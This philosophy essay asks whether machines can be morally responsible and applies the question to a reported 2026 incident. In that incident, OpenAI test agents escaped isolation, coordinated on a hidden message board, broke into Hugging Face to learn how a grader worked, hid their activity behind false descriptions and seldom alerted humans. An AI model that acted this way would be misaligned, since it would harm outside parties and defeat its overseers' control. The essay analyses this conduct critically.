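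In 2016 John Danaher described a related *retribution gap*. When someone causes terrible harm, other people want him punished. If a robot causes it, they may want punishment just as much but find nobody who deserves it, and they may then punish a scapegoat. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, gives the desire for revenge little weight because it also drives long cycles of violence. In any case, wanting to punish the aircraft doesn't show that it deserves punishment, even if watching someone crush it might make a dead soldier's father feel better.

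### Does blame require the ability to suffer?

Sparrow's argument about the machine is roughly this:

1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is an appropriate target of blame, and therefore of punishment.
2. It is an appropriate target of punishment only if we can at least imagine punishing it.
3. Punishing an agent means making it suffer.
4. We can't make a machine of this kind suffer.
5. Therefore such a machine is not morally responsible.

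Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to using such machines in war. Sparrow admits that we could do things to the aircraft that look like punishment. We could fine it if it earned wages, lock it up, send electric shocks through its sensors, or destroy it. But a grieving mother wouldn't be satisfied to hear that it was "suffering" because nobody had oiled its gears or because it couldn't go online to play chess.

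The suffering has to be real enough that if we punished the aircraft and it turned out to be innocent, we would have wronged it and would owe it something. Sparrow's responsible machine must therefore be a moral patient as well as a moral agent. He points out that armies want robots so they can avoid losing soldiers, and building such a machine would defeat that purpose because its loss would matter as much as a soldier's death.

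Suffering punishment can't require physical pain. The patients Danziger tested never felt any, but if one of them robbed a bank, she would presumably hate being in prison and missing her children.

Suppose instead that a man never feels distress, though he enjoys music and good food. He poisons his aunt for her house, and prison doesn't bother him. Few of us would think him blameless. If he had given his own house to a homeless family, we would praise him, and we could reward him with a concert ticket. Sparrow says that his argument applies to reward as well as punishment, so it seems to imply that this man could deserve praise for the gift but not blame for the murder, which is hard to believe.

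Sparrow could answer that prison makes the man worse off by depriving him of concerts, whether or not he minds. This seems a better account of punishment anyway. Champagne and Tonkens observe that nobody gives an anaesthetic to a man who is about to be whipped, because it would defeat the purpose. But American prisoners executed by lethal injection usually get a sedative or an anaesthetic first, and they are still punished, because they lose their lives. If a loss is enough for punishment, the aircraft doesn't have to be able to suffer, but it must have something to lose. Zlatev thought nothing could have meaning for an agent that had nothing to lose, and it is unclear whether pursuing a goal is enough to give the aircraft something to lose.

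Even so, someone can be to blame when there is no longer any way to make him worse off. In January 1661, supporters of Charles II dug up Oliver Cromwell's body, hanged it and stuck the head on a pole, because he had helped to have the king's father executed. This was an absurd way to punish Cromwell, but whether he was to blame for the execution depends on what he did in 1649, not on whether he could still be punished.

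Sparrow requires only that punishment be *conceivable*, and Cromwell could have been punished while he was alive. But his case makes the step from blame to punishment look less obvious, and we can question that step too. In 2007, Angela Smith distinguished between being blameworthy and being someone others should actively blame. A man whose careless driving killed his own daughter may be blameworthy even though nobody should reproach him. Gogoshin applies this distinction to robots, which could be responsible even if blaming them were always pointless.

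If sanctions make sense only for agents with something to lose, and the aircraft has nothing to lose, it isn't accountable, but it could still be answerable. Sparrow said the families are entitled to know the killer's reasons. If the aircraft bombed the soldiers because guards are expensive, it made a judgment about what their lives were worth, and we can say that the judgment was appalling. On Smith's view, responsibility requires nothing more, provided this really was the aircraft's reason and not just an explanation it gives afterwards, as Champagne suspects of robots generally.

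Champagne also thinks pain matters because an agent that can't feel it can't be deterred. He compares autonomous robots with sociopaths and wonders why they would care that others care. But an agent can avoid losses without feeling them. If the police stopped a delivery robot for an hour every time it broke the speed limit, a robot that planned its route to deliver as many parcels as possible would slow down. Deterrence requires the agent to have goals, and retribution seems to be the only purpose of punishment that requires more than that.

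### Fining a company

Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, is supposed to have complained that a corporation has no soul to damn and no body to kick. Courts still punish companies, usually with fines, which may suggest that an agent can be punished without being able to suffer. Champagne and Tonkens reply that a fine works only because it hurts the company's human members, for instance by reducing their profits. A robot has no members, so it can't be hurt in this indirect way.

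This reply only partly succeeds. Suppose a court had convicted the company that ran the *Herald of Free Enterprise* and fined it heavily. Much of the cost would have fallen on shareholders who knew nothing about the bow doors. If punishment has to make the guilty suffer, such a fine would be a very poor punishment. Anyone who thinks the company would have deserved it must therefore think punishment has some other purpose.

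A fine can also change what a company does without any human suffering. If zombies had replaced everyone in the company, they would still have fitted the warning lights to avoid another fine and keep the money for new ships. But a zombie company couldn't give the victims' families the satisfaction of knowing that someone felt the loss. So Champagne and Tonkens are right that retribution requires someone to suffer, but wrong to think incentives do. This doesn't settle whether the company was to blame.

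### Accepting the blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that we can't punish the aircraft or fairly blame its programmers. But they think that before it takes off, a general or a president could publicly volunteer to take responsibility for whatever it does, including things nobody could predict. They call this "blank check" responsibility and regard it as a burden that comes with high office. A ship's captain already accepts blame for what her officers do, even when nothing she did led to it.

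They admit that this resembles scapegoating, but the general, unlike a scapegoat, consents. The arrangement should also make people more careful, because a general who expects to go to prison if the aircraft massacres prisoners will want to test it thoroughly. If no general is willing to sign, the army shouldn't use the aircraft. A cynic might say that the army will find another general after each massacre. Champagne and Tonkens answer that people learn from disasters, and that fewer generals would volunteer.

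Consent largely answers Sparrow's worry about punishing people unfairly, but it is less clear that it can transfer blame. If a woman offers to serve her brother's prison sentence, she doesn't become the person who robbed the shop. The general who signs becomes liable, in Hart's sense. She may also be to blame for using a dangerous weapon, but she would be even if she hadn't signed. Champagne and Tonkens think that blame needn't follow causes, because people can link two things by agreement, as they link the word "chair" to chairs. But people can't settle by agreement who decided to kill the soldiers, as they can settle what a word means.

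The general's signature has no bearing on whether the aircraft itself is responsible. If she signed the same document for a platoon of adults, they would be as responsible as before, and signing it for a pack of dogs or a minefield wouldn't make the dogs or the mines responsible. Champagne and Tonkens don't claim otherwise. They say that in a real sense we still should hold the robot responsible, but can't.

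### Can blaming a machine make it responsible?

Daniel Tigard would start from the way people respond to the machine. He contrasts two views. On one, responsibility is a process, and holding someone responsible comes before their being responsible. On the other, responsibility is an objective property, and we have to find out who has it. Tigard doesn't fully accept either view, but in *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021) he locates responsibility primarily in the practices of a moral community, and he thinks our communities now contain artificial agents.

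He doesn't claim that these agents can have the same sorts of responsibility as people. He relies on Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility, so a machine with no regard for others might be answerable for its judgments without being accountable. He also thinks that treating some AI systems as if they were moral subjects may help people keep up their moral concern for each other.

Champagne replies that blaming a robot cannot make it responsible. In Champagne's example, you are on holiday in China when officials arrest you for spying and demand to know where you have hidden a briefcase. You say that you don't know. State television reports that you refuse to cooperate, and soon more than a billion people blame you, but you still don't know where the briefcase is. If blame could make a robot responsible, Champagne argues, enough blame should also be able to give you that knowledge.

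The story shows that people aren't blameworthy just because enough others blame them. But a practice can create a status even if people sometimes misjudge who has it. Offside exists in football only because people adopted a rule, yet referees sometimes call players offside when they aren't. Responsibility might likewise depend on our practices, and the holidaymaker would then be innocent by the standards of those practices.

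Another of Champagne's examples may even help Tigard. A woman worked as a nurse in Quebec hospitals for twenty years before officials discovered that she had no licence. There was apparently no evidence that she had done the job badly, but people insisted that she wasn't a real nurse. Champagne takes this to show how much people care about what is real. But being a nurse depends partly on recognition by the right people, which she never had.

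Tigard's view is hard to defend once we ask what the community is recognising. If the aircraft is answerable because it makes judgments about reasons, our practices merely acknowledge that it is answerable. If it makes no such judgments, we could still pass a rule that aircraft count as responsible, much as a legislature can make anyone liable. But the soldiers' families might ask whether the aircraft understood what it was doing to their sons, and the rule would not change the answer.

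Blame can help make an agent responsible over time. Parents tell off a five-year-old as if he already understood what he did, and this is partly how he comes to understand. A machine that learned from criticism might develop in a similar way, and it would then be responsible because of what it had become.

### Rule-abiding robots

Gogoshin also begins with our practices but thinks they have less to do with people's minds than philosophers suppose. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment gives him a reason to keep his next promise, because resentment is unpleasant. But the resentment isn't what made breaking the promise wrong. Gogoshin concludes that blame directly trains only behaviour. We can't see people's motives, and when someone does the right thing we rarely ask about them.

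Gogoshin argues that if this is what our practices do, a responsible agent is one that can reliably follow the moral rules of its society. A robot could do this without feeling anything, assuming engineers can build those rules into it or get it to learn them. It would then be a member of the moral community. Gogoshin supports this with Strawson's suggestion that morality, at its most basic, is the set of rules people must observe for a society to exist.

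But if the man missed the move because he was in hospital, his friend would stop resenting him, even though the man's behaviour was the same. We have to infer people's reasons from what they do, but we are still trying to find out their reasons.

Gogoshin's standard also has an odd consequence, which Gogoshin accepts. On this view, adults who constantly break moral rules aren't really responsible, because they can't follow those rules reliably. A man who has burgled two hundred houses would be less responsible than a man who has burgled one, though in practice we tend to treat them in nearly the opposite way.

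Gogoshin concedes that robots couldn't meet all the demands of accountability. They couldn't feel guilty, and forgiving them would make no sense, so blaming them would leave a "blame vacuum". Gogoshin proposes that institutions should help victims, as they should when a human wrongdoer can't make amends. This proposal is sensible, but it means the argument establishes something closer to reliability than to responsibility as most people understand it. If the aircraft had spared prisoners on a hundred earlier missions, that would have been a good reason to trust it, but it wouldn't settle what the aircraft deserves for bombing prisoners on the next one.

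### Going by appearances

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, thinks we should stop asking what goes on inside robots. He argues that because nobody can look into another agent's mind, if a robot appears to be a free and rational moral agent, we are justified in treating it as responsible to the extent that it appears to be one.

Coeckelbergh calls this *virtual* responsibility, and says it should lead at most to virtual blame and virtual punishment. Designers could build a robot that looked miserable when people told it off. Someone could then take revenge on it without hurting anybody, though he worries that this would make society less humane. He didn't think any robot in 2009 appeared to be a moral agent, so for the time being he would blame users and designers.

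A jury, though, uses appearances as evidence of what the defendant intended. Coeckelbergh admits that some reconstructions of a crime are better than others, and the obvious explanation is that they are closer to what happened. He also compares moral life with the theatre, where a good actor really seems to have his character's desires. But when the actor playing Macbeth comes out of Duncan's room with blood on his hands, the audience doesn't believe he has killed anyone, because they know more about him than how he appears on stage.

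The standard is also much easier to meet than in 2009, because chatbots can now apologise and explain what they should have done. By Coeckelbergh's test, some might already be virtually responsible. Their developers could presumably end this by training them to sound more mechanical, without changing how they make any other decision. If the aircraft's makers can increase or remove its virtual responsibility by changing how it talks, that isn't the responsibility the soldiers' families were asking about. Virtual responsibility may still help predict how people will react to a machine.

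## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face: the conditions applied to real agents

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face. Unlike the example of the aircraft that bombed surrendering soldiers, this case is real, and investigators could read much of the reasoning that the agents wrote down during the attack.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It launched tens of thousands of agents, gave each one a program to break into, and told it to use one particular weakness in that program. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the open internet. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into in the specified way, which they hadn't intended.

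OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

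The agents were trying to pass tasks that many of them couldn't do. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without breaking into anything, but believed that an automatic marker would read the record of their work and disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marker worked, and less to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest period, 97 showed an interest in the marker. OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were worried about, so they could have handed in their answers on the first night and passed.

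The investigators had six days to examine more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. That model is related to the agents under investigation, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without a note in the text.

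### What the agents did and didn't show

Words such as "believed" and "wanted" describe patterns in what the agents wrote and did. Searle would deny that they believed anything.

| Condition | What the reports show | What they leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Agents distinguished the program they were allowed to attack from Hugging Face's systems. | Whether they grasped what a break-in means for the people it affects. |
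| Sign use | Agents invented names, mailboxes, vetoes and signatures, and copied each other's inventions. | Whether the signs had any value for the agents themselves. |
| Moral competence | Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical. One refused to join. | Whether moral considerations produced these statements, and why they so rarely changed what agents did. |
| Control | Agents revised their plans when they met obstacles, requests and vetoes. | Whether most of them could have stopped for a moral reason. |
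| Consciousness | Agents wrote excited remarks, which are weak evidence of experience. | Whether any of them experienced anything. |
| Punishability | Agents tried to protect their chances of passing, and some gave them up to help others. | Whether failing was bad for an agent in any sense that punishment requires. |

The evidence is best for sign use. One agent found the message board hard to read because everyone posted in the same place, so it decided to introduce a new convention, a mailbox under its own name where others could leave replies. A few minutes later it tried to leave a message in another agent's mailbox, but that agent didn't have one. Other agents adopted the convention over the following day. After one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign important messages in a way that others could check.

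These look like the conventional signs that Parthemore and Whitby required. Nobody had asked the agents to invent signs, and the signs affected what other agents did next, so they are better evidence than a chatbot's fluent answer. But the agents started with English, which they had learned from human writing, and Zlatev would say that a mailbox can't mean anything to a system with no life to maintain.

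The evidence on moral competence is much less favourable to the agents. One agent noted the fact that mattered: "The user only authorizes target server". Another recognised that attacking an outside company went beyond its task, then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." People say things like this too, and we don't usually accept them as excuses. The agent resembles the imaginary one that saw at once that the nephew was exploiting his uncle and still sent the nephew the money.

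Some agents did show moral restraint, but inconsistently. One found that it could send email from a stranger's account, and considered writing politely to a researcher to ask for access to some data. It first asked the other agents for their consent, and obeyed when one of them vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person. The agent that objected appears to be the one that had found the first way into Hugging Face. A human burglar might also refuse to lie to someone, so this inconsistency doesn't prove that the agents had no conscience. But other agents gave their work false, harmless-sounding descriptions, apparently so that people at Hugging Face wouldn't notice it. Fischer and Ravizza require a responsible agent to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, and it is hard to find one here.

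The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. One reasoned that reporting a problem wasn't its task, and another that there was no user to tell. They didn't look for anyone else, although agents had reached the public internet by then. A human guard who watched colleagues commit a robbery would need a better explanation for not reporting it.

One agent's refusal suggests that the attackers could have refused too. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. But one agent read about the attack, judged it malicious and decided to stay out. It probably ran on the same model as most of the attackers, so its decision is evidence about what they could have done. We can't get this kind of evidence about a human thief, because we can't run a second copy of him.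 The comparison is still imperfect, because the agent that refused had seen different messages and may have been reasoning differently.

Training may also have made the attack more likely. According to an OpenAI technical report, the company trained the research model when agents already had an unauthorised message board and a route to the internet. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to cooperate with other agents in some situations. If training had taught them to treat a request from another agent as an order, they would have a partial excuse, as a child brought up in a gang does. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose, so we don't know how strong that excuse is.

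The agents at least behaved as if they had something to lose, which matters for whether they could be punished. Each had a limited budget of computation, and some experiments were likely to use up an agent's only chance of passing. One agent had promised to run such an experiment, and other agents pressed it to keep its promise. It wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, then added "Yet continuity and fairness says go" and apparently went ahead. It wrote as if it was making a sacrifice, but a planning system could weigh its own score against other agents' scores without caring about either. OpenAI later deactivated the research model and encrypted it. Floridi would call that censure. It would be punishment only if the model, or something else, was worse off as a result.

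### The model, the copy or the group?

Even if something among these agents deserved blame, it isn't obvious what it would be, because hundreds of agents ran on the same numerical weights, and most of them stopped running before anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack.

One candidate is the model's weights. They lasted longer than any agent, and they help explain why so many agents behaved alike. But weights do nothing until someone runs them, and the same weights probably produced both the agents that attacked and the one that refused. Blaming GPT-5.6 Sol as a whole would also mean blaming the same model that now helps schoolchildren with their homework. We don't hold a woman responsible for what her identical twin did, even if we suspect she would have done it too.

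A single running copy is a better candidate. It read the messages, wrote down reasons and acted. The investigators found that a name on the message board usually belonged to one agent throughout, and agents made some effort to avoid being mistaken for each other. When the agent that had started the board met a new copy with the same task and a larger budget, it gave the new copy its notes. The new copy chose a name to distinguish itself, called the first agent its predecessor, and then gave other agents hundreds of assignments. It would be strange to blame the new copy for work the first agent had finished before the new copy arrived, but it could be answerable for continuing that work.

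Copies are hard to question or punish because they don't last. The eleven agents that did most to coordinate the attack had all stopped by early on 12 July, so Hugging Face could not have demanded an explanation from them. Some also had their memory reset to an earlier point. But a person who forgets a crime can still be guilty of it, and so can one who has died. Similarly, a copy that has stopped or lost its memory could still have been responsible while it ran.

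An engineer could perhaps give the old transcript to a fresh copy of the model and question that copy. This would be like questioning someone who had read the suspect's diary, except that the copy might be much closer to the original, because a language model's memory of a task consists largely of the text in front of it. If so, we may have to decide whether the copy is the same agent before we can decide whether it should apologise.

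The last candidate is the group. Agents called themselves a "collective", divided up the work, and did things that no single agent could have done. Of List and Pettit's three conditions for a responsible group, judgement is the doubtful one here. The ferry company had a board that could have discussed the warning lights and voted. The agents had a custom of announcing a plan and waiting for objections. One small team used it sensibly, but another agent waited about 40 seconds before going ahead. No agent seems to have asked the group whether to attack Hugging Face. One agent posted a discovery, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in.

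That looks more like a riot than a company decision. We normally blame rioters individually, even if none of them would have smashed a window alone. Shoemaker's distinctions let us divide the blame differently. If a readiness to cheat is part of the model's character, the model might be the right target for a judgment about character, while only a running copy could be asked why it took a particular action.

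### Whom people held responsible

OpenAI said in its public statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that its models took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" while under reduced safeguards. It had already said that the models had no malicious intent. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may be true, but someone who breaks into an office to read a file is still a burglar even if he damages nothing inside.

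The same technical report gives several reasons to blame people. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents in a test of the same kind and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July investigators discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and restarted its tests two days later. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

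So the case leaves a smaller responsibility gap than Matthias's galloping robot dog does. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face on 11 July, but several people knew that agents were getting out.

### Machines as a shield

Many people worry that if we blame machines, their makers will avoid blame themselves. A company could say that its model was misaligned, much as companies announce that they have dismissed the employee responsible. The statement may be accurate, but it draws attention away from whoever decided not to stop the run.

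California has passed a law against one version of this defence. According to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), since 1 January 2026 a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI under this law, OpenAI could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, but not that the agents had acted on their own. The rule applies whether or not machines have minds, much as the woman who hires a hitman can't excuse herself by saying that he acted on his own.

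Other states have gone further and denied AI systems legal personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had enacted such laws by 2024, and that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. At the end of June, bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri, and the Nonhuman Rights Project was challenging Utah's law in court. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), Ohio's bill would declare AI systems nonsentient and prevent them from owning property or bearing liability.

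Oklahoma's sponsor said he wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". That is a sensible aim, since a legal person with no money couldn't compensate victims. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* also quotes him as saying that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, but whether AI should have rights is a separate question from who should pay for accidents. Companies can be liable although they feel nothing, so declaring that a machine feels nothing doesn't settle who should pay, and California addressed liability without such a declaration. The Regulatory Review objects that the state laws have no expiry date or procedure for reconsidering them if the science changes. It suggests that Oklahoma's ban could lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it, which would protect victims just as well in the meantime.

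### Behdadi and Munthe's proposal

Behdadi and Munthe think philosophers should stop asking whether machines are moral agents, because people in this debate often mean different things by the term and even a clear answer wouldn't tell anyone what to do. They would instead ask how far artificial systems should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding someone responsible. The answer would depend on the value of the machine's work, the harm it might do, and the wider effects of including it. They compare very advanced systems to children, whom adults gradually come to treat as responsible.

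They also argue that it is better to treat some things as moral agents that aren't than to exclude some that are. They admit to a *demarcation problem*, which is that there may be no rule that keeps machines out without also excluding some people we want to include. In the Hugging Face case, we might exclude any agent that goes along with wrongdoing because its peers are doing it, but that would also exclude a large part of the human race.

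In this case, their proposal would probably begin with what the agents' role should have included. OpenAI could make reporting wrongdoing part of every agent's job, give agents someone to report to, and consider their record when deciding how much independence to allow them. It could also ask them to justify what they did and correct them when the justification was bad. The agents already had practices like these among themselves, with no human taking part. They held each other to promises, respected some vetoes and apologised for false alarms.

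Someone who worries that blaming agents will shield people from blame would look first at the staff who saw the alarms and the managers who restarted the tests. She would leave all legal liability with the company and want the courts to ignore any claim about the agents' guilt. Most of this is compatible with Behdadi and Munthe's approach, because an agent could have a duty to explain itself without being able to take on anyone's liability.

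Treating a mere tool as a moral agent does harm if the people who ignored the warnings escape criticism as a result. Even if the agents deserved blame, that wouldn't reduce the blame anyone at OpenAI deserved. But the public may think it does, which is a good reason to examine the company's conduct first.

We also can't avoid the old question for long under this proposal. If OpenAI gives an agent more independence because of its explanations, OpenAI needs to know whether those explanations describe what led the agent to act, and experiments on earlier models suggest that they often don't. Some readers of the investigators' report wanted to honour the agent that refused to take part. It deserves credit only if it refused because the attack was wrong. It wrote that the attack was wrong, which is evidence that this was its reason but doesn't prove it.
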